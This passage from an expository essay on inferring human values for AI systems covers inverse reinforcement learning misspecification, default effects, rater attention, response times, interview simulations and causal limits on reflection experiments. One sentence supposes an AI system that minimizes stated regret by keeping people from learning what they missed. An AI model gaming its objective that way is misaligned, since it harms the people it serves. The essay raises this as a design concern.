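The last result is what we would expect from the impossibility proof. The network's imprecision also worsened the others. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the loss is an estimation problem, which better networks could reduce.

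The version that learned from scratch was the worst at inferring what demonstrators wanted but the best at predicting what they did. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of a perfectly rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% for the version that learned from known rewards. Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that a model's accuracy on observed signals is weak evidence that it has the unobserved ones right.

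With real people, someone has to supply the known goals. A chess player presumably wants to win, but a father playing his daughter may want her to win. Researchers can check whether a planner learned on one task with a known goal predicts behavior on another, but they can't run this check on tasks whose goals are in doubt. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person's planner stays the same across tasks, because people use different rules of thumb for different problems. Denny's mistakes at chess may therefore reveal little about whether buying the piano is a mistake.

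### Choices that survive a change of framing

Economists have also tried to identify preferences without a detailed theory of error. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on choices that stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. In their approach, one option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. But a dataset usually shows each person choosing under only one arrangement, or frame, so we can't tell whose choices would have stayed the same. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to work with such data.

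Suppose a company randomly assigns its new employees to one of two pension rules. Under one rule, employees are in the plan unless they opt out, and 90% stay in. Under the other, they have to sign up, and 40% do. If nobody acts against a default because it is the default, anyone who would sign up would also stay in. So 40% would enroll under either rule, 10% would enroll under neither, and the remaining 50% would follow the default.

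Goldin and Reck assume that the default doesn't change what people want, and that those who would do the same under both rules are doing what they prefer. Support for enrollment among these consistent employees is then $0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80\%$. If a share $x$ of the default-followers would prefer to be in the plan, support among all employees is

$$0.4 + 0.5x,$$

which could be anything from 40% to 90%. It is 80% only if the default-followers resemble the rest, so that $x = 0.8$.

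The range widens if some employees are contrarians, who enroll only when enrollment isn't the default. Contrarians opt out when enrolled automatically, so at most 10% of employees can be contrarians. If 10% are, only 30% would enroll under both rules and nobody would refuse under both, so support could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority might even prefer the option that most people reject under both rules. For example, if 60% sign up under one rule and 70% stay in under the other, true support could be as low as 30%.

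They applied the method to a large health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrollment in 1998. The share of employees who enrolled was 49% under the old rule and 86% under the new one.

| Assumption added | Share who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| None about contrarians | 35% to 100% |
| No contrarians | 49% to 86% |
| No contrarians, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enroll as default-followers | 49% to 78% |
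| No contrarians, and default-followers resemble consistent employees | 78% |
| No contrarians, and default-followers resemble consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race | 75% |
| No contrarians, and within each such group the employees with least at stake follow the default | 69% |

The last three rows give precise answers, which differ only because their assumptions differ. Data can count against some of these assumptions. Enrollment rose in every group of employees after the firm made it the default, whereas a fall in any group would have shown that some employees were contrarians. Groups with a larger share of consistent employees also tended to be more in favor of enrolling, which makes it doubtful that default-followers resemble the rest.

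A further experiment can narrow the range. Suppose the first company simplifies its forms, and now 50% of employees sign up when they must opt in and 75% stay in when they are enrolled by default. The share who follow the default has fallen from 50% to 25%. Those who stopped following it include 10% of all employees who now enroll under both rules and 15% who now enroll under neither, so only 40% of this group prefer to enroll. Overall support must lie between 50% and 75%, which rules out the earlier figure of 80%. Goldin and Reck call a change like the simpler form a decision quality instrument. It works if it makes some people less sensitive to the default, makes nobody more sensitive, and doesn't alter what anyone wants.

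None of this helps with mistakes that people make under every frame. Someone who cares too little about the future might refuse a pension under both rules, and Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would count the refusal as her preference. Similarly, Fred would ask for box A whichever box was the default. Consistent choices may reveal what people want now, apart from the influence of irrelevant details, but an idealized target also requires correcting Fred's belief about the boxes.

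### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers have proposed much broader assumptions. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what he believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's constraints bear on separating values from mistakes. Under the rationalization principle, we should attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's behavior reasonable. Under the principle of charity, we should attribute the beliefs and desires that we think someone with his life history ought to have, roughly those we would have had in his place.

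The rationalization principle excludes the Nora who hates cake and always does the opposite of what she wants, but not a Nora who wants paperclips and believes that eating cake creates them. The principle of charity excludes this second Nora, because we wouldn't have formed that belief or desire if we had lived her life. The network that began as a rational planner relied on a version of the rationalization principle, and without it the score fell from 86% to 3%.

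Lewis thought constraints like these should settle what Karl believes and wants, except where nothing satisfies them all perfectly. If someone proved that two different accounts of Karl satisfied every known constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. This comes close to choosing assumptions because they identify the quantity we care about, which Koopmans and Reiersol warned against. Lewis could answer that the constraints are part of what we mean by belief and desire. But then they are conventions about how to interpret people, and Karl's behavior can't confirm them.

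Charity also brings in the interpreter's own values. Someone who finds it obvious that Denny should donate his $10,000 may call the piano a lapse, while a musician may call it a considered choice. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn what Denny would want after reflection, because the answer then depends partly on who is interpreting him.

A designer could try to supply fewer assumptions by giving an algorithm a few labeled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases and letting it generalize. Armstrong (2020) considers this approach in *Learning human preferences*. In his optimistic scenario, the algorithm learns enough from the examples about what a preference is to understand psychology papers and novels, and it learns the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled. He argues that anchoring, the bias that makes people offer more for chocolates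 after seeing a high number, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. An algorithm might then learn the examples correctly and misclassify everything else. It couldn't rely on the papers to correct it, because it would treat them as more behavior to predict.

Armstrong adds that a more intelligent algorithm would not solve this, just as a perfect learner still misclassifies images if its labels are wrong or too few. Researchers could test the algorithm on labeled examples held back from training. That would show how well it had learned the labelers' distinction between preferences and biases, but not whether that distinction was correct.

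### How nearly right must the assumption be?

Nobody will describe the human planner perfectly, but some errors do little damage. If an observer assumes that a noisily rational person is twice as reliable as she is, he will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, but they will rank every plan in the same order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a person who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. An observer who assumes the usual formula for noise will get some of her rewards wrong but still work out which actions are best for her.

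Errors about the discount factor are much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. Reward functions 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. The paper's theorem covers any model of behavior in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including the standard models of perfect and noisy rationality. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true reward function.

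The two-state world shows how this happens. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.89, but the observer believes it is 0.90. He sees the agent stay in A, and return to A whenever it starts in B. Shaping with $\Phi(B) = 200$ produces these rewards:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 180 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −20 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −200 |

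At a discount factor of 0.90, the optimal policy for the shaped rewards is exactly what the agent does, so the observer can't rule them out. Suppose a system maximizes them using the agent's real discount factor, 0.89. Staying in A is worth $1/0.11 \approx 9.1$, and moving to B for good is worth $180 - 20 \times 0.89/0.11 \approx 18.2$, so the system leaves A and never again gets anything the agent values. It would have stayed in A if it had planned with 0.90, but the theorem implies that whichever discount factor a system uses, some true reward functions will lead to large errors.

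Skalse and Abate prove the same about errors in the observer's beliefs about what actions lead to. Suppose the bus goes to the beach 51% of the time and to the museum otherwise, but the observer thinks the odds are 50%. He then can't rule out the rival rewards of −504 for the beach and 506 for the museum. Under those rewards, the ride is worth 1 at the odds he assumes, but −9.1 at the real odds.

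In both examples, enormous rewards cancel out only if the assumed number is exactly right, so limiting the size of rewards helps a lot. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, shaping can make the system leave A only if the true discount factor is about 0.8 or lower. On the bus, the same limit keeps the inferred value of the ride between 0.82 and 1.18. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward.

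Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the policy itself, which might come from a slightly wrong model or a finite sample. Suppose Nora is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ and values cake 0.001 more than fruit. She picks cake 50.025% of the time. If she valued fruit 0.001 more, she would pick cake 49.975% of the time, so an error of 0.05 percentage points can reverse the conclusion. The theorem holds for every continuous model of behavior. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate explain that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and that it would be natural to exclude such people. Mistaking a preference this weak for its opposite would also do Nora very little harm.

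Hong and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and a technical property that Hong and colleagues did not show to be common. In experiments, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of human bias could cause large errors, but that these errors shrank as the model improved.

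The kind of error may matter more than its size. In the maze experiments, an exact planner built for perfectly rational demonstrators still scored between 87% and 99% on demonstrators with biases but no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because most biased demonstrators eventually reach the best square, and identifying that square is often enough. The same planner scored only 9% on demonstrators whose only error was noise. So a designer can't judge a model of human error only by how closely it resembles people.

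### Is there a rational person to recover?

Most of these methods assume that people have preferences and that something interferes with acting on them. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that much of behavioral economics treats a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and tries to recover what the inner agent wants, although psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

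In Infante and colleagues' main example, Joe takes cake in a cafeteria because it is at the front of the display, and would have taken fruit if the fruit had been there. He already knows what cake and fruit are like. Infante and colleagues see no reason why the display would stop affecting him if he had unlimited information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control. Reasoning can't determine which dessert he feels like eating. If they are right, his preference between cake and fruit is undefined, and a better model of his mistakes won't reveal it.

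The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. An example from Bernheim and Rangel supports him. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. We can call this a mistake because they didn't notice the car, without assuming they have a complete and consistent ranking of everything else. But this defense works only for mistakes we can recognize independently, and Joe doesn't seem to be making one.

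Bernheim and Rangel's own approach avoids the objection by accepting an incomplete ranking. Joe sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. Goldin and Reck likewise say that if someone thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences that matter, they can stop after finding what the consistent choosers want. On that view, 40% of employees at the company with two pension rules want to be in the plan, 10% want to be out, and the other 50% have no preference to discover.

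That conclusion seems hasty for pensions, where people may follow the default because the form is tedious. In the example, simplifying the form led half of the people who had followed the default to choose for themselves, which suggests that they had a preference all along. Infante and colleagues could answer that the simpler form led these people to create a preference, and the enrollment figures would be the same under either explanation.

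## What do ratings, interviews and text add to choices?

Researchers could also ask the employees whether they had wanted the pension all along. People can comment on what their choices leave open. Nora might say that she takes the cake every time and always wishes she hadn't. Ruth, whose bets fit almost any probability of a flood, might say she thinks a flood is about 10% likely. Someone who can't influence the weather can still say how much a sunny day is worth to her. Edelman, of the School for Social Design, sketches questions an interviewer could ask to learn what someone values and whether a particular choice expressed it.

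But speaking is also behavior. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers everything Nora does, including what she says, so the proof applies to her stated regrets as well as her choice of dessert. She may regret the cake. She may love it and have learned that people approve of regret. Or she may want nothing at all and produce these sentences anyway. Asking her whether she means it doesn't settle the question, because her reply is also part of the policy.

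People don't take every regret at face value. A man who turns down a bad bet and then sees that he would have won may regret a sensible decision. At mile 20, a marathon runner may regret entering, then sign up for another race the next week. Listeners interpret such regrets using what they already believe about people, and a designer would have to write down assumptions of this kind. A system that only tried to minimize stated regret could succeed by preventing people from learning what they had missed.

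### If people mostly mean what they say

Suppose people's reports are sincere, so that they say what they believe about their own wants, and competent, so that those beliefs are true. This assumption greatly narrows the possible explanations of their choices. If Nora says she would rather have fruit, the assumption rules out every explanation in which she would rather have cake, however well it fits her behavior. If Ruth says the chance of a flood is 10%, her bets then show that she values a dollar nine times as much in a flood as otherwise.

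A more believable assumption is that reports are *mostly* sincere and competent, but it identifies less. If 70% of the people in a cafeteria report preferring fruit, and at most 10% of everyone there reports wrongly, the true share is between 60% and 80%, but we don't know whose reports are wrong. The problem is worse for one person, because if at most 10 of Nora's 100 answers are wrong, her answer about cake could be one of them. Asking about cake in ten different ways helps if her errors are independent, but not if a wish to seem healthy affects all ten answers. Contradictions between her answers would be evidence against the assumption, but her answers could also be consistent and wrong.

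Even perfect reports of this kind describe only what people want now. Fred is sincere when he asks for box A, and he is right that he wants it. To report an idealized target, people would have to say what they would want if they learned things they don't yet know. Denny can guess how he would feel about the piano after vividly imagining the lives his $10,000 could save, but this is a forecast that a friend who knows him well might make just as accurately.

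What people say they want also needs interpreting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of people and no other value by more than a quarter, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to state unpopular views. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers by value agreed only moderately. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences, so longer interviews would probably clear up some of the confusion.

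### Raters with limited attention

Companies that train chatbots rely heavily on a narrower kind of report, in which a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Such comparisons can reveal a great deal if the rater is rational and the rater's errors follow a known formula. The conclusions we can draw also depend on what raters think they are comparing. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* proposes that people judge a stretch of behavior by its regret instead of by the rewards collected.

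Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who don't notice everything. If a share $p$ of them choose answer X over answer Y, the log-odds of that choice are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and in Xing's model

$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the rater would judge X to be after taking in all the relevant information, so it is a modest kind of idealized target. The multiplier $\beta$ measures attention. The default $\eta$ covers anything that favors X regardless of X's value, such as coming first or looking more polished.

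Suppose 60% of raters choose X, so that the log-odds are 0.405. Very different situations fit this.

| Difference in value, $\Delta$ | Attention, $\beta$ | Default, $\eta$ | Share who would choose X with $\beta = 1$ and no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 (X is slightly better) | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 4.05 (X is much better, but few notice) | 0.1 | 0 | 98% |
| −1 (X is worse, but looks better) | 1 | 1.405 | 27% |

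More raters would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't help us choose between the rows. Any values for the answers and any levels of attention can fit the result if each default is set to make up the difference. If we assume there are no defaults, a majority shows which answer is better, but not by how much. An even split still shows nothing, because the answers may be equally good or the raters may have missed a serious flaw in one of them. Xing worries most about the second possibility, because a trainer would want raters to catch a subtle error in a fluent answer.

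Low attention increases the number of ratings needed to tell which answer is better, even when we know $\beta$ and there is no default. This number grows with $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many ratings. At zero attention no number of ratings is enough, so the problem is one of identification rather than estimation.

Unequal attention can also mislead the standard method of learning from comparisons, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of raters choosing one answer over the other. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But if the three pairs come up equally often,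 the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first because the method treats B's large margin over C as a sign of B's value.

The data in this example do at least show that a single set of scores can't explain the choices. If it could, the log-odds for A over C would be 2.4, the sum of those for A over B (0.4) and B over C (2.0), but they are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistency made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. In simulations where a single set of scores was correct, it averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

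That is decent evidence against a single set of scores, but weaker evidence about attention. Combining votes from many people and questions could create inconsistencies even if everyone paid full attention. The effect was also small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Consistent votes wouldn't have proved much either, because if raters give polished answers a fixed bonus, the scores can fit the votes perfectly and still include that bonus.

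To observe attention more directly, Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. Some people were six times as sensitive to it as others. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times were informative. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

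### Which group is happier?

Happiness surveys also don't measure how large differences are. Suppose people in two towns call themselves not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. In Ashby the shares are 10%, 70% and 20%, and in Brook they are 25%, 45% and 30%. If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, Ashby has the higher average, 1.10 to 1.05, but if we score them 0, 1 and 3, Brook does, 1.35 to 1.30. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right, because they only give the order of the three categories.

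Happiness can also vary among people who give the same answer. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, found that such answers identify which group is happier on average only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. With two possible answers, everyone in one group would have to say "happy" and everyone in the other "unhappy".

Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this works only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. If Ashby's curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and Brook's has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, Ashby is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness $h$ with $e^h$ produces a long upper tail like that of incomes. Nobody's answer changes, because everyone stays in the same order, but the averages become 2.7 for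 Ashby and 10.0 for Brook. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, Bond and Lang found that plausible transformations of this sort reversed the standard results.

Answers on a three-point scale can't establish that happiness is distributed differently from income, or that people treat the steps as roughly equal, though one can argue that the first is probably true and the second may well be.

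### What response times reveal

The tilted bars suggest that response times could also be evidence. People tend to answer faster when they are less undecided, and psychologists have found this in many tasks, including choices between foods and between gambles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern to infer preferences from inconsistent choices.

Someone who picks tea over coffee 60% of the time may still like coffee more on average. Suppose her feelings vary from day to day, so that tea is better by 1 on 60% of days and coffee is better by 3 on the other 40%. Coffee is then better by 0.6 on average. If we assume nothing about how her feelings vary, we can't tell from her choices which drink she likes more on average.

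Her response times can. If she sometimes wanted coffee that badly, she would choose it fast. Let $F_T(t)$ be the share of her tea choices that she makes within time $t$, $F_C(t)$ the same for coffee, and $p$ the share of all her choices that go to tea. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that coffee can't be better on average if

$$(1-p)\,F_C(t) \le p\,F_T(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

She chooses tea at least as often as coffee within any time limit we pick. Equally fast choices mean equally strong feelings, so every strong leaning toward coffee is matched by a leaning toward tea that is at least as strong. The proof doesn't require knowing how strong a feeling a given response time indicates.

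Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, apply the idea to surveys as an answer to Bond and Lang. If Brook's happy residents were ecstatic, they should say "happy" quickly. With two possible answers, Ashby is happier than Brook if, within every time limit, more of its people have answered "happy" and fewer have answered "unhappy". Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online and adjusted for each person's general speed using the time they took to answer a question about marital status. Follow-up questions confirmed that people with more extreme views had answered faster in all 28 comparisons.

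The method could then rank the groups' averages in every comparison about attitudes to risk and satisfaction with work and social life. It could do so in only some comparisons about overall happiness, and it often could not in those about patience. It failed completely when the survey offered a middle answer. Someone in the middle category who becomes happier moves away from the boundary with the lower answer and toward the boundary with the higher one, so how quickly she answers does not show how happy she is.

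In the company with two enrollment rules, choices alone showed only that between 40% and 90% of employees support the pension. Response times can narrow that range. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) assume that the two rules push an indifferent employee equally hard in opposite directions, and that she decides equally fast under both. Anyone who stays in under automatic enrollment faster than she does prefers the plan, and anyone who stays out under the sign-up rule faster than she does prefers not to have it. We don't know how long she takes, but the shares of employees in these two groups must add up to 100% at her response time. Suppose that within 30 seconds 65% have chosen to stay in under automatic enrollment and 35% have chosen to stay out under the sign-up rule. True support is then 65%. They tested the method on an earlier experiment that also included a neutral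 version of the choice, and their estimate was very close to the neutral result. The method wouldn't help with employees who never open the form, since they have no response time.

These results replace assumptions about hidden feelings with assumptions about response speed, which researchers can partly test. Liu and Netzer still assume that everyone draws the line between "happy" and "unhappy" at the same level. Bond and Lang tested whether people report happiness in the same way, and the data consistently rejected this. People also differ in how fast they work, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times only to rank comparisons within similar groups, such as those by the same rater. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61 to 83% of the data.

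A more basic limit is that speed measures only how strongly someone feels when choosing. People can choose quickly out of habit or because they haven't noticed a flaw. Fred would probably ask for box A very quickly, and a rater who misses the error in a fluent answer may pick it without hesitating.

### Simulating people from interviews

Interviews let people explain themselves, and language models can now use the full transcript. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the study's first results, the simulations matched people's answers to the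 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

The latest version of the study, which uses a newer model, gives a fuller picture.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share that match the person's answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
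| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A different model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the scale that produced the figure of 85%, so the early result was less impressive than it sounds. The improvement over demographics is real, though, and interviews also helped to predict personality. They didn't help with economic games, in which people divided or invested real money. Simulations that used interviews and survey answers predicted these choices no better than the average choice did, and they played more like profit-maximizers than the real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express without showing how those values turn into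 behavior. If a man describes himself as generous and then keeps the money, the interview and the game together can't show whether he failed to live up to his values or described them wrongly.

Later studies vary the information given to the model. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulations of attitudes to retirement that use only demographics with ones that also use survey answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts groups' survey answers without using interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar surveys, its predictions were off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 when every group was assumed to answer like its country as a whole. *Conditional Endorsement* uses simulated adults with different levels of skill to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

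Suppose these methods improve until a simulation of Denny matches every answer he gives. We could then simulate him picturing the lives he could save and choosing again, but his interviews can't show whether he would actually make that choice. The model has to predict it from other people's data, so we would be assuming that Denny would react as they did. This is like assuming that people who don't return a questionnaire resemble those who do.

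The scoring also penalizes idealization, because a simulation that answered as a better-informed Denny would lose points whenever the real Denny disagreed. People changed about one in five of their answers over two weeks, so even a perfect match with someone's first answer wouldn't show that the first answer was the more considered one.

### An unlimited archive

An AI system could read a lifetime of someone's diaries, messages and emails and still be unable to tell which action is best. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove that this can happen even with an archive of unlimited length. Their example is a diarist deciding whether to join a church. Two possible worlds share every message and every reported feeling but differ in a preference about commitment that the diarist hasn't yet expressed. Joining is best in one world but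 not in the other.

Any procedure that relies only on the archive will do the same thing in both worlds. If it recommends joining with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in the first world and at most $1-q$ in the second. It therefore has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them, and more entries of the same kind don't change this. Recommending that the diarist wait can also be an error, since waiting is itself an action.

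The proof is short because it assumes that two such worlds exist, which is the hard part to establish. It doesn't show that any real person's archive leaves this much open, and for many decisions a lifetime of diaries would surely be enough. Diaries are less likely to identify an idealized target, because people rarely write down how they would react to arguments and facts they have never encountered.

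A real archive also contains other people's words and, increasingly, those of AI systems. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small language model 32 invented sets of records and asked about each set twice. It answered 45 of the 64 questions correctly. When they added five copies of an AI-written summary that contradicted the original record, it answered 32 correctly, even though the copies were labeled as summaries. An interpretation an assistant offered once could look like well-supported evidence of what someone wants just because later summaries repeated it.

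According to Alpay and Alpay, a reliable declaration of preference, a justified restriction on which worlds are possible, or an intervention could tell the two worlds apart. Relying on a declaration means assuming that the diarist is sincere and competent, and a restriction is itself an identifying assumption. An intervention, such as giving the diarist the missing information and time to think and then observing what they decide, could produce evidence that no archive of past entries contains.

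## Can experiments show what people would want after reflection?

An experimenter can give people information and time to think, and then observe what they want. Let $V(d)$ be what a person wants after an amount $d$ of information and reflection. Today's wants are $V(0)$, and the idealized target is $V(d^*)$ for some much larger amount $d^*$. (A single number is a simplification, because the order of the arguments can matter too, as it did for Maya.)

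Suppose $d = 1$ is an evening spent vividly imagining the lives that Denny's $10,000 could save. If he does this and then donates the money, we have observed his $V(1)$. We haven't observed what he would have done that week without the exercise. A friend might have talked him out of the piano anyway. We also can't now find out how he would have reacted to the exercise if he had spent the previous evening with a great pianist. Each person goes through only one sequence of experiences, and each experience changes the person before the next one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the same point about medicine. Once patients have taken a drug, nobody can rerun the trial to see how the same patients would have done without it.

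### What randomized groups reveal

Researchers get around this by comparing groups. Suppose 1,000 people face Denny's choice, and a coin flip decides whether each person does the exercise. Suppose also that 50% of those who do it donate, compared with 20% of those who don't. The coin flips make the groups alike on average, so the exercise raises the donation rate by about 30 percentage points. With unlimited participants, we would know this average effect exactly.

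We still wouldn't know whose minds the exercise changed. It might have persuaded 30% of people to donate and put nobody off, or it might have persuaded 50% and put off the 20% who would otherwise have donated. In both cases, 20% of people would donate without the exercise and 50% would donate with it.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of gap in general. It builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining.

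| Layer | Example | Data that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Do people who have read about malaria donate more? | Records of what people read and gave |
| Doing | How many people would donate if we gave them the exercise? | A randomized experiment |
| Imagining | Denny bought the piano without doing the exercise. Would he have donated if he had done it? | Usually neither of these, without further assumptions |

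As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it, their causal hierarchy theorem holds that for almost all causal models, complete data from one layer are not enough to answer some questions about the next. For each such question, another model fits the same data but implies a different answer. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

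*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example that shows how much an experiment can miss. In terms of Denny's choice, suppose the donation rate is 50% both with and without the exercise. The exercise may have no effect on anyone, or it may reverse everyone's decision, turning donors into piano buyers and piano buyers into donors. A randomized experiment would find 50% in both groups either way.

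If we assume the exercise never puts anyone off donating, we can conclude that it persuaded exactly 30% of people in the first experiment. But Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to let us infer counterfactuals in general from experiments, even if we know the order in which everything happens.

Despite the theorem, experiments still reveal the average effect, and the first one shows that the exercise persuaded at least 30% of people. When $d^*$ is small, a designer can also avoid the third layer by giving Denny the exercise and then serving whatever he wants. That reveals $V(d^*)$ for the path he took, but not whether an equally reasonable path would have led him to want something else.

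### Amounts that nobody has tried

Most proposals for an idealized target require far more reflection than any experiment could provide. If researchers randomly assigned people to 0, 10 or 20 hours of study and discussion, and found that 20%, 40% and 50% of each group donated, respectively, those results would not determine how many would donate after a thousand years of reflection.

If each further 10 hours adds half as much as the previous 10 hours did, the share rises to 55% at 30 hours and levels off at 60%. If each further 10 hours instead adds 10 points less than the previous 10 hours did, the share is 50% at 30 hours, 40% at 40 and 20% at 50, and soon reaches zero. Both curves pass exactly through the three observed points. A larger experiment would measure those points more precisely, but it wouldn't favor either curve.

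A fourth group with 30 hours would distinguish these two curves, since one predicts 55% and the other 50%. Other curves would agree up to 30 hours and separate later, perhaps because people first encounter an important argument after 1,000 hours. Inferring $V(d^*)$ from any experiment requires an identifying assumption about how $V$ continues, such as that changes keep shrinking. Experiments can disprove this assumption within the range they cover but can't confirm it beyond that range.

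Even if the share of people who donate levels off, individuals may still be changing their minds. If 60% donate after 100 hours of reflection and 60% after 200, they may not be the same people. Following the same participants over time would help detect such changes, but only for as long as the study lasted.

### Choices that break people's own rules

Several experiments have given people a small amount of idealization, usually by showing them that their choices conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), 110 people, mostly students, chose between gambles for money. One rule the study tested is that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Someone breaks this rule if they choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switch to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 gamble is removed.

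Participants in the experiment first saw six standard rules of rational choice, illustrated with colored circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves. They then chose among gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. All the decisions could affect their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to check whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

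Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. But those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance). A follow-up with 500 people online tested only the independence rule, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one you prefer.

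| Rule that the choices broke | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, in the laboratory (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed rules, in the laboratory (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people were far more willing to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than a reversed one, which suggests that they regard many of these violations as mistakes. But people online changed their choices to fit the reversed rule as often as the sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive participants. Even so, a revision alone doesn't show that someone has understood a rule and agreed with it.

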